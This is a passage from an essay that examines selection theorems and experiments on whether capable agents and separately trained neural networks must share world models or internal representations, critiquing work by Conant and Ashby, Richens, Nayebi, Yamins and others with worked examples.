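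*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) tries to avoid this mistake. Because humanity is the only example of general intelligence available for study, the paper counts something as a requirement only if a system without it could not acquire some substantial class of skills. Each requirement also needs support from at least two independent research traditions. The evidence comes from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. The paper reduces 30 candidates to 23 "constraints" and examines six in depth: the connection between symbols and the things they stand for, causal reasoning, having a body, taking part in a culture, taking part in institutions, and reasoning about other agents' incentives. The other 17, including curiosity, emotion and a model of oneself, remain candidates.

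Necessity is the right test, but agreement between disciplines isn't a good way to apply it. Anthropology, law and economics all study people, so their agreement is closer to three descriptions of one case than to three cases. For example, Bakshi argues that an agent whose symbols have no connection to the physical world couldn't be a witness or sign a contract. That may be true, but people designed courts for people, and an agent that no court would hear might still be able to learn any subject. The paper concedes that the evidence doesn't rule out general intelligence in a system without a body. It makes the more moderate claim that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone can't, which could be true even if general intelligence doesn't need those structures.

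Even if all 23 constraints are necessary, they may still allow many kinds of mind. Bakshi argues that no constraint reduces to another, partly because many different lower-level arrangements could realise each one. If so, two minds could satisfy them all through very different mechanisms.

Imagining one design that solves these problems without a particular feature is enough to show that the feature isn't required. Showing by reflection alone that a feature is required is harder, because failing to imagine such a design proves little, especially when the only general intelligence anyone has studied is human.

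### The good regulator

A selection theorem is a proof that any system that performs well enough on certain tasks must have a certain internal structure. In an early and influential attempt at one, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show that anything that controls a system well must build a model of it. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates its surroundings to help its owner survive.

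In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system's state and a regulator's response together produce an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for instance, the bird's flight and the hunter's aim determine whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

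Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes less varied by favoring the response that leads to the outcome that is already more common overall. So if a regulator makes outcomes as uniform as possible, all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. One of those responses is enough, so the simplest such regulator follows a rule that assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

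This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a passenger has to keep coffee from spilling on a moving train. One passenger tilts the cup to counter every lurch, which requires some grasp of how the train moves. Another puts a lid on the cup and leaves it there. The second passenger also has one fixed response to each state of the train, because the response is always the same. By this definition the lid is a model of the train, although it contains no information about the train at all. (Entropy also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so a passenger who always pours the coffee on the floor regulates perfectly.)

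Conant and Ashby admit that some equally successful regulators aren't models even in this sense, but they call those regulators unnecessarily complex. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, and people still debate whether the paper shows what its title claims.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay by the researcher John Wentworth, points out another fault. The proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so the regulator never has to work it out. The essay repairs this with a regulator that receives information in two parts. The regulator has to store what it will need from the first part before the second part determines which task it must do. For example, a machine might look round a kitchen in the morning and find out only in the evening whether it has to fetch the blue cup, count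 the clean cups or lay the table.

The repaired theorem assumes that the machine makes the best possible decisions and stores as little as it can. It also assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the machine ought to believe would change the best decision in at least one of them. What the machine stores is then equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the kitchen, given what it saw in the morning. This can fairly be called a model, and the machine needs it because the tasks vary so much. If it knew in the morning that it would only ever have to fetch the blue cup, it would need to store only what helped it fetch that cup.

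Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, for a narrower problem. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a working copy of whatever generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for instance, the controller needs a part that can produce the same hum. But the principle covers only perfect control of a known class of signals, and few of the problems humans solve are like that.

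### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

A world model is internal structure from which one can work out what an action would lead to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, and that one can regard any policy (a rule for choosing actions) as implicitly containing a world model. Some researchers deny that intelligence needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can come to behave intelligently by continually sensing and acting, without building an internal picture of the world.

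Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each next state is. Their agent can see the whole state of its world and receives goals that may have several steps, such as filling a cup and then carrying it to a table. They assume that, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time.

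The proof shows how to infer probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a cup placed on a narrow shelf stays there 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter gives the agent the goal of placing the cup there 100 times and having it stay either at most 50 times or more than 50 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A capable agent will choose "more than 50". The experimenter then repeats the test with 60, 65 and so on in place of 50, and the agent switches to "at most" at around 70. Dividing the switching point by 100 gives the probability the agent is in effect acting on.

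If the true probability is P, the error in this estimate is at most the square root of 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)). For the shelf, with δ at 0.1, the estimate must be within about 7 percentage points of the truth for goals of up to 101 steps, and within about 2 for goals of up to 1,001 steps. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails. But if a cup falls off a better shelf only once in a hundred times, goals of up to 101 steps allow an error of about 1.5 points. That is more than the probability itself, so the agent needn't have learned that the cup can fall off that shelf.

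The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A cup that can smash violates the last assumption, because the agent can't get back to the state in which the cup was whole. Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to any agent that is good enough, regardless of how it works or how it was trained.

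Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violated their assumptions. They trained the agents on random sequences of events in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error in the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal length. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the agent being reliable at everything, at least in tiny worlds.

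An agent doesn't need a world model to achieve goals that take a single action. To put a cup where it is most likely to stay, the agent only has to know which place is best. It will choose the shelf over the table whether the cup's chances of staying put are 90 per cent on the shelf and 80 per cent on the table, or 20 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that watching an agent that is perfect at such goals, but has no other abilities, can't put any useful limit on a transition probability. So the argument that solving human problems requires a world model depends on people being able to pursue goals with several steps, which they can.

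Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't become general without learning a world model. This is true in their sense of "world model", but having one in that sense implies little about how an agent works. Their method uses only the agent's choices, so it gives the same result for any two agents that choose alike. One of them might imagine the consequences of each action before choosing, while the other, like Block's conversation machine, might look up its action in an impossibly large table. Both contain the same world model by this definition. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the policy encodes a model, but don't show what, if anything, the agent uses it for.

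### What low regret requires

In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proves a family of selection theorems with weaker assumptions. The agent may choose partly at random, it has to do well only on average over a set of tests, and in most of the results it can't see the whole state of the world. Nayebi derives all of the theorems from simple arithmetic about bets.

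Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a cup is in the cupboard, and the true chance is 75 per cent. An agent that always bets "yes" wins 75 per cent of the time, and one that always bets "no" wins 25 per cent. The margin m is the distance between the true chance and an even chance, here 0.25. The best possible agent wins with probability 1/2 + m, and each bet on the wrong side reduces the chance of winning by 2m. Regret, δ, is the shortfall as a share of the best possible chance. If the agent bets on the wrong side with probability w, its regret is therefore 2mw divided by 1/2 + m, which simplifies to

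δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

The equation also works in reverse, so a low regret limits how often the agent can be on the wrong side. For any bet with a margin of at least γ,

w ≤ δ / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

If γ is 0.25, c(γ) is 1 divided by 1.5, or two thirds. An agent with a regret of 0.05 can then make at most 0.05 ÷ 2/3 = 7.5 per cent of its choices on the wrong side. Checking this forwards, an agent that bets "yes" 92.5 per cent of the time wins 71.25 per cent of its bets, which is 5 per cent less than 75. The limit depends heavily on how clear the bet is:

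| Chance of the likelier outcome | Most choices on the wrong side, if regret is 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 51% | no limit |
| 60% | 15% |
| 75% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 5.3% |

An agent with low regret must therefore get clear bets right most of the time, though it can bet almost any way on close ones. To get clear bets right across many situations, it needs some way to tell which outcome is more likely in each. Nayebi calls any mechanism that can do this a predictive world model in a minimal sense.

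The result is weaker if only the agent's average regret is limited. Suppose that average is 0.05. If only half the bets in a test are clear, all of the agent's regret could fall on them, so the limit of 7.5 per cent rises to 15. If only a tenth are clear, it rises to 75 per cent, which hardly restricts the agent. Nayebi's theorems include the share of clear bets for this reason. They also require clear bets in both directions, because otherwise an agent could do well by always answering "yes".

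Human-level ability also does not guarantee low regret. Regret compares an agent with the best possible agent, whereas human-level AGI only has to do as well as people. If people had a regret of 0.3 on bets with a 75 per cent favourite, a machine that matched them could bet against the favourite 45 per cent of the time. The theorems therefore require the most internal structure for problems that people solve nearly as well as possible, and much less for problems that people handle badly.

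For agents that can see everything, Nayebi uses the same arithmetic to recover a world model, much as Richens and colleagues do. Longer goals again make the estimates more accurate, but here they can't remove all of the error, because the agent is only assumed to do well on average. With γ at 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the guarantee allows an average error of 7.5 percentage points however long the goals are, and no choice of γ brings this below 5.

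When the agent can't see everything, simple bets reveal less. Suppose the cup has a 60 per cent chance of being in the cupboard in one house and a 90 per cent chance in another, and everything the agent could later observe depends only on whether it is there. The best bet on every question is then the same in both houses, so an agent can bet perfectly without distinguishing 60 per cent from 90. Nayebi uses a case like this to prove that even perfect betting doesn't generally reveal the underlying probabilities.

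A different task does require the distinction. The agent can choose between betting that the cup is in the cupboard and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the cupboard to a 55 per cent ticket but not to a 65 per cent one, it is treating the chance as about 60 per cent. With ten tickets, from 5 per cent to 95 per cent, and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 5 percentage points. People do make choices of this kind, for instance when they decide whether insurance is worth the price, so it seems reasonable to count them among human problems. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the work of Richens and colleagues to agents with a partial view, but Nayebi notes that the goals in it remain fully observed.)

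Some knowledge can't be obtained even from a perfect recovered world model. Suppose a cup falls half the time whether the agent puts it on the left or the right of a shelf. In one world, a tremor shakes the whole shelf half the time, and the cup falls wherever it is. In another, a tremor always tips one end of the shelf, left or right at random, and the cup falls only if it is at that end. Each action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities in both worlds, and an agent that can't observe the tremors can pursue any goal equally well in either. But a cup that fell on the left would also have fallen on the right in the first world, and would have been safe there in the second.

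A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if something had been different. Nayebi proves that a complete record of what each action tends to cause doesn't generally answer such questions. Bakshi counts counterfactual reasoning among the requirements for general intelligence, partly because courts need it to decide who is liable. Both can be right if answering counterfactual questions is itself one of the problems that human intelligence solves, but we can't infer the ability from success at pursuing goals alone.

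Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge if it must cope with changes to how its world works as well as with new goals, rather than with new goals alone. When two things always change together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which causes the other, but it may go wrong once someone interferes with one of them.

### Memory, modularity and changing regimes

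Nayebi's theorem about memory goes further and constrains the agent's internal state. Suppose an agent faces a closed cupboard. An hour ago it either put a cup inside or left it in the sink, and the cupboard door looks the same either way. Someone may have moved the cup since, so the chance that it is inside is 75 per cent after the first history and 25 per cent after the second. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it has to bet the same way after both, and it will be wrong after one of them. Its average regret over the two histories is at least one third, even if it bets at random. If 30 per cent of a test consists of such cases, an agent whose memory confuses the histories in all of them has a regret of at least 0.1. An agent with lower regret must have internal states that distinguish the histories in at least some of these cases, because it can't tell them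 apart from what it currently sees.

Earlier proofs recovered an agent's world model by giving the agent different tasks and comparing its responses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a related case, in which the agent isn't told its task or environment. It has to infer both from what has happened so far, so anything it knows about the world has to be in its memory.

Another of Nayebi's results concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, such as questions about where things are and questions about what people want. As average regret approaches zero, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't imply that the mind has separate parts, because an undivided memory that records everything would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also guarantees little about rare tasks, and with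 an average regret of 0.05, it guarantees nothing about a block that makes up one test in a hundred.

A third result concerns regimes, which are lasting conditions that change the right answer to the same question. Suppose a flatmate puts clean cups in the cupboard when in a good mood and leaves them in the sink when in a bad one. The closed cupboard looks the same either way. An agent with low regret must have something in its memory that tracks the flatmate's mood, at least when the mood changes which bet is clearly right. Nayebi compares such internal variables to emotions, which also persist and influence many decisions at once. This is a claim about organisation, and he says it doesn't depend on any theory of emotion or experience. The comparison is loose, because a note reading "bad mood today" would satisfy the theorem even if it influenced only bets about cups.

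Nayebi's theorems show that a competent agent must preserve certain information, but not whether it must keep that information in specialised parts, in something like a mood, or in an ordinary list. They therefore don't establish Nayebi's stronger suggestion that modular specialisation and emotion-like tracking of regimes should emerge across the architectures of increasingly capable AI systems, as inevitable consequences of competence.

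The theorems also require only the distinctions that the tests cover. An agent that never has to answer a question about a cup's colour needn't remember it, however good it is at everything else. To apply the theorems to human-level AGI, one would have to specify the human problems as a collection of weighted tests, and a different collection could require a mind to contain different things.

### The same memory under different labels

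The result closest to the claim that few kinds of mind are possible concerns two agents that take the same tests. An agent with low regret must distinguish histories that call for different clear bets. Nayebi adds a condition called minimality, which requires that the agent's memory make no other distinctions. Nayebi proves that, as regret approaches zero, two minimal agents must sort the histories on which they are tested into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. For example, one agent's memory might be in state A whenever the cup is in the cupboard and state B whenever it is in the sink, while the other's would be in states 7 and 2 respectively.

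Unlike the contravariance principle, which is a tautology that only counts agents, this theorem establishes a similarity between them. But it assumes minimality, a strong condition that the definition of human-level AGI doesn't require. People aren't minimal, since they remember details no one will ever ask about, such as which song was playing when they put the cup away. With γ at 0.25, an agent also isn't minimal if it remembers the difference between a 55 per cent chance and a 65 per cent chance when no clear bet depends on it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to agents that know more than the tests require, and a mind that can do everything people do may well be one of them.

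Scarce memory could push agents towards minimality, for the same reason that it rules out enormous lookup tables. Wentworth's corrected version of the good regulator theorem also assumes that storing information uses scarce resources, and Yamins and Nayebi need a minimality condition to prove closer agreement between neural networks on hard tasks. How close real systems come to being minimal is an empirical question.

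Even two agents that meet the condition can work very differently. A memory with only 16 possible states can be relabelled in about 21 trillion ways, all of which are equivalent under the theorem. Suppose one machine remembers a kitchen as a list of objects with their coordinates and another remembers it as a picture. If both record the same distinctions, each memory can be translated into the other. But to tell whether the cup is to the left of the kettle, the first machine subtracts one number from another, while the second scans its picture. Roman numerals and ordinary digits also represent the same numbers, but the usual method of long multiplication works only with the digits.

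The theorem also does not limit how difficult the translation may be. A machine could encrypt its memory, making it unreadable without the key, and still agree with an unencrypted machine up to relabelling. The theorem does not cover how an agent turns its experience into a memory, or a memory into a bet. One agent might calculate probabilities step by step, while another compares the present case with examples stored in a fixed part of its machinery. In Marr's terms, the two can share the information the problem requires and still use different procedures.

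## Do separately trained networks find the same solution?

The theorems about capable agents allow two minds to store the same facts in forms that are very hard to translate into each other. Researchers can test whether this happens in real systems by training many neural networks and looking inside each one. A network begins with random connection strengths, which training adjusts to improve its answers. The narrowing claim is most likely to hold for two networks that have the same layout and training data and differ only in their random starting points. If even these networks reach different solutions, machines with less in common are unlikely to reach the same one. A shared solution would be only modest evidence that the problem allows no other, because the networks have much more in common than the problem.

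### Matching units and matching mixtures

A typical network for recognising pictures has units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its connection strengths, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose network A has one unit whose total is positive for objects with handles and another whose total is positive for hollow objects. In network B, one unit's total is the sum of A's two totals, and the other's is the difference between them. The two layers hold the same information, but neither of B's units matches either of A's. Yamins and Nayebi call two layers weakly aligned if multiplying by constants and adding is enough to turn one network's totals into the other's. They call the layers strongly aligned if each unit in one matches its own unit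 in the other, apart from a change of scale. The layers in A and B are weakly but not strongly aligned.

One might expect such pairs to be common, since there are endless ways to mix two numbers. But the mismatch causes trouble as soon as the totals go through the fixed function:

| Object | A's totals | A's outputs | B's totals | B's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, hollow | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
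| Handle, solid | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| No handle, hollow | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| No handle, solid | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

B's first unit outputs 2 for the hollow object with a handle and 0 for the other three. No weighted sum of A's outputs plus a constant can reproduce this. A formula that gives 0 in the last three rows must have 0 for its constant and both weights, so it also gives 0 in the first row. If B's next layer relies on that unit, the next layers of the two networks won't be weakly aligned.

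Yamins and Nayebi reverse this reasoning. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every lower-layer unit used for the task in one network must have a counterpart in the other. For the function in the table, a unit counts as used if its total is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and if it connects to the next layer.

This suggests a way to measure how hard a task is. Let m be the fewest units that a network of a given layout can use in a layer and still solve the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the total number of units in that layer. By the theorem, at least m/d of the layer's units have counterparts. If a task needs 600 used units and the layer has 768, at least 78 per cent of the layer's units must have counterparts. If the layer has 7,680 units, the guaranteed share falls to about 8 per cent.

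The m/d bound is only a minimum, so the wider networks may match much better than it guarantees. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike, which the bound can't explain. But the example shows that a hard problem doesn't force two networks to match if they have far more units than the problem needs.

Yamins and Nayebi think that real tasks probably use a moderate or high share of each layer, partly because language models keep improving as developers increase their size, data and computing power together. This suggests that the extra units do useful work. Their argument is reasonable, but m depends on how accurate the network has to be. Units that help a model surpass people may not be needed to match them. If the network only has to match human ability, m stays fixed as developers build wider layers, so the guaranteed share shrinks. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating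 m by removing units, or by retraining narrower networks, to see when performance drops.

### The zipper

The theorem assumes that two layers are already weakly aligned, so the weak alignment itself needs another explanation. The clue came from an experiment by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They trained several copies of one image network, varying only the random starting point and the order of the training pictures. They then showed the copies the same pictures and tried to predict one copy's activity from another's with a linear formula, the kind that weak alignment allows.

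The formula worked well for the units' totals at every layer, but only moderately for the outputs of the middle layers, after the totals had gone through the fixed function. At the next layer, the totals were close to linearly related again. Thobani and colleagues call this repeated weakening and recovery of the linear relationship "zippering".

Part of the apparent divergence between the copies comes from how it is measured. The predictions become much better if one undoes the fixed function, applies a linear formula and then reapplies the function. A far more flexible method, a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, did not do substantially better than this. So most of what the copies share at a given layer is about as simple as weak alignment would suggest.

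The same experiment gives less support for strong alignment, because pairing individual units across the copies predicted their outputs less well than the linear formula did. Yamins and Nayebi cite other work on image networks in which pairing individual units succeeded clearly more often than chance. Together, these results suggest that individual units in real networks match partly, and that mixtures of units match rather better.

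Yamins and Nayebi also prove a theorem that could explain the zipper. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, and every layer is minimal (roughly, it has no redundant units), then, apart from rare exceptions, the networks must also be strongly aligned at each earlier layer, working back towards the input. The reasoning resembles the table of cups. If two layers differed in a way that mattered, the next fixed function would increase the difference, and the final layers couldn't align.

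Two networks can give the same answers and still not meet the theorem's conditions. Shown the same picture, one network might assign "cup" a probability of 90 per cent and rank "bowl" second, while another assigns "cup" 60 per cent and ranks "vase" second. Both answer "cup", but their last layers may not be weakly aligned, and without that alignment the zipper can't start.

Real networks also don't agree perfectly at the last layer, so Yamins and Nayebi give a version of the theorem that tolerates some error, but the error can grow with each layer further back. If it can double at every layer, the squared mismatch at the last layer has to be 256 times smaller to give the same guarantee five layers back as one layer back. The approximate theorem may therefore give only a weak guarantee for the early layers of a deep network unless the final layers agree very closely or the error grows slowly.

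Minimality is the assumption most likely to fail. A layer with two copies of the same unit isn't minimal, and developers often give networks more units than they need. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are close to minimal because spare neurons waste energy, but they leave testing this in brains and artificial networks to later research.

The exceptions are another difficulty. Some networks have layers that each change the data but together change nothing, much as translating a sentence into French and back can leave it unchanged. If one network had such layers and another didn't, their layers wouldn't correspond. Yamins and Nayebi prove that minimality rules out most such cases and that the rest are vanishingly rare among all possible settings of the connections. But training doesn't pick settings evenly, so it could still favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason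 why it would, but again leave the question open.

Finally, the networks have to be built from similar parts. They may differ in width, and even in depth if one compares corresponding steps, but the proofs depend on what the fixed function does. For transformers, the design behind today's language models, the results are mixed. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running store of information that passes from layer to layer. Strong alignment can hold for the units and other components that write to this store, but the store itself is only weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi point to work by Wolfram and Schein on several dozen language models, in which layers at the same relative depth encoded inputs similarly even when the models had different numbers of layers. (All these models learned from human writing, which is another possible cause of the similarity.)

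Yamins and Nayebi conclude from these theorems that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. But human-level AGI doesn't have to be a minimal solution, and it doesn't have to consist of layers of units that add and multiply. So the theorems show how a hard problem could narrow the mechanisms within one family of designs, but they don't apply to other families.

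### Networks that remember

Huang and colleagues studied networks built for problems that unfold over time, as many human problems do. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connections less alike. These findings are compatible in Marr's terms, because similar changes in activity suggest a similar procedure, while the connections are closer to the machinery that carries it out.

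Yamins and Nayebi explain the result by pointing out that renumbering or rescaling units, or adding redundant ones, can change a network's connections without changing its computation. Renumbering can't explain the result, because Huang and colleagues had already allowed for it. Redundant units could, but networks that have them aren't minimal, so the zipper theorem doesn't apply to them.

Difficulty was only one of the things that Huang and colleagues varied. They also changed how strongly training reshaped the networks' internal activity, how many units the networks had, and whether training penalised complicated or numerous connections. Besides activity and connections, they compared how the networks coped with unfamiliar tests, in which a delay or a whole trial lasted twice as long as in training:

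| Change | Activity over time | Connection strengths | Performance on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger reshaping of activity | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty on connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The second row shows that networks can process the training examples in increasingly similar ways while differing more and more on examples outside their training. Huang and colleagues think this may be because the networks fitted the training examples too closely. Whatever the cause, similar activity on known problems doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on new ones.

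Networks that are more alike still differ. As a check, Huang and colleagues split the activity of a single network into two halves and found that separate networks differed about ten times more, on average, than the two halves did. When they compared snapshots of activity, ignoring how one moment leads to the next, the effect of difficulty was no longer consistent. They argue that snapshots are the wrong thing to compare in a network that works by changing its activity over time. That seems right, but the result again depends on the choice of measure.

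Other experiments found a small number of distinct solutions. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings solved the same tasks in qualitatively different ways, but simplified descriptions of their activity fell into a handful of classes. In the 2026 experiment on rhythm switching, some networks changed rhythm by altering the strength of their oscillations, and others used interference between oscillations. These results fit a moderate version of the narrowing claim, in which a problem allows several kinds of solution rather than one.

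The strength of a network's initial connections can determine which kind of solution it finds. In *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) review research on two ways of learning. In lazy learning, the initial random connections are strong, so a large network already turns its inputs into patterns varied enough to solve many tasks by adjusting only the final step. Its internal patterns stay nearly random. In rich learning, the initial connections are weak, so training has to build internal patterns that reflect the task.

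One task they discuss is to judge pictures of trees by their leafiness or their number of branches, depending on a signal. After rich learning, a network largely discards whichever feature doesn't matter at the moment, whereas after lazy learning it keeps both. The problem and the layout are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

Ordinary training may also miss solutions that would work. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for them. Researchers train one network in the usual way, then train a second with a penalty for any activity that a linear formula could predict from the first network's activity. Each later network is penalized in the same way against all the earlier ones. On standard neuroscience tasks, the usual solutions held information in a stable pattern of activity, while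 the alternatives held it in activity that kept changing. Some of the alternatives did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions outside their training.

So the agreement between ordinary networks here comes from the search rather than the problem. Yamins and Nayebi could answer that these tasks are too easy, or that the alternative networks aren't minimal. The theorem would still hold in either case, but many of the experiments that seem to show convergence used equally simple tasks, so they would no longer be good evidence about what such tasks require.

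### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied dispute about whether networks find one procedure or several concerns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with any number of hours. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because counting starts again after 12. Researchers train networks on this small problem because they can work out in detail what the networks have learned.

Earlier researchers had found a network that placed each number on a circle and added the angles. On a clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. To add the angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

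*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that very similar networks often used a different procedure. They found the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers, which requires only addition. For 8 and 6, this point lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 420 degrees again. The procedure fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then always the centre of the clock. This is true of both 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and 2 and 8, which add up to 10. A network can avoid this problem by placing the numbers on several circles in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle aren't opposite on another.

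The procedure a network used depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input. A gradual change in either could cause a sudden switch from "clock" to "pizza". Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the pizza procedure side by side. This looked like a clear counterexample to convergence, since networks used two different procedures to get the same correct answers to the same small problem.

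*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result in arithmetic. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first clue allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each circle provides a vaguer clue of this kind by favouring a set of answers that includes the right one. The right answer is the one that all the circles favour.

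McCracken and colleagues describe this scheme as a template, and they allow that very different clock or pizza circuits might fill it in. So at this stage the two papers weren't contradicting each other about the details. McCracken and colleagues counted one procedure where the other paper counted two because they described the procedures more abstractly.

This abstract description predicts something that the problem alone doesn't, which is that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours. Going from 100 hours to 10,000 should roughly double it. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this growth across many clock sizes and several network designs. Networks with a single hidden layer and a fixed code for each number were an exception. They learned every possible circle, which for a face with 59 hours means 29.

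A later paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), does contradict the original claim. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published with the 2023 paper, and examined all the units belonging to one circle together rather than one at a time. In both networks, the activity patterns formed the same flat disc, with two directions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variation. A true clock network should have produced a ring at this stage. After examining hundreds of circuits, they conclude that the clock procedure is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

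Both papers describe the same saved networks at about the same level of detail, so this is a real conflict. The later analysis seems stronger because it compares whole groups of units, but it also found a new difference. When the network received the codes for its two numbers side by side instead of added together, its activity formed the surface of a doughnut, with four directions of about equal importance. Adding the right pairs of the doughnut's coordinates produces the disc. So the networks still differ in how much information they keep about each separate number, depending on how the engineer chose to combine the codes.

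Modular addition has many kinds of solution, despite this uniformity. For a clock face with 59 hours, a table with 3,481 entries would give every answer correctly and fit easily on any computer. This is consistent with the contravariance principle, which implies that a problem this easy should have many kinds of solution. The networks mostly find one of them because of how people build and train them.

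### The same behaviour with different insides

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly how much two networks can differ internally while giving the same output for every input. Their analysis covers networks with two layers of connections and no nonlinear function between them.

The smallest such network multiplies its input by one number and then multiplies the result by another. If the task is to multiply by 6, the two numbers can be 2 and 3, or 6 and 1, or 0.01 and 600. For an input of 1, the internal value is 2, 6 or 0.01, but the output is always 6. Larger networks have much more freedom. Braun and colleagues studied a network that learns where each of several items belongs in a tree of categories. They found a perfect solution in which the internal points representing the items formed the shape of an elephant. Researchers often compare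 representations by tabulating how similarly a network encodes each pair of inputs. For this network, the table had a great deal of structure, none of which came from the categories.

The freedom disappears under certain limits, such as requiring the connections to be as small as possible, measured by the sum of their squares. The sum is 13 for 2 and 3, 37 for 6 and 1, and about 360,000 for 0.01 and 600. The lowest possible sum is 12, when both numbers are the square root of 6 or both are minus that. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest connections in larger networks also all have the same table of similarities. In these solutions to the task with the categories, items close together in the tree have similar codes.

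Noise in the connections has a similar effect. If each number in the small network is slightly wrong at random, the typical squared error in the output is proportional to the same sum of squares, so it is 30,000 times larger for 0.01 and 600 than for the balanced pair. Noise in the input affects every version equally, because each multiplies it by 6. Braun and colleagues find that networks need task-specific representations to withstand noise in their connections, but not to withstand noisy inputs or perform well on new examples. Their simulations suggest that the same holds for networks with a fixed function between the layers.

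This supports the narrowing claim in an unexpected way. A network can perform well, even on new cases, with almost any representation, but unreliable parts can narrow the range. As with lookup tables, the problem rules out few solutions unless there is also a physical limit. A machine with very reliable parts, such as a digital computer, would be under less pressure from noise than a brain.

Braun and colleagues' results are compatible with Yamins and Nayebi's because they concern different comparisons. If we ignore inputs that are irrelevant to the task, a linear formula can turn the elephant into the sensible arrangement of categories, so the two are weakly aligned even though their tables of similarities differ. Strong alignment doesn't apply, because without a fixed function between the layers, nothing singles out one mixture of units over another. Yamins and Nayebi themselves point out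 that just adding copies of existing units to a network can drastically change its table of similarities.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more vivid example, comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a dot and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other in the ordinary way to draw the same skull. The picture shows a network's output for every possible input, so no test of their outputs could tell the two networks apart.

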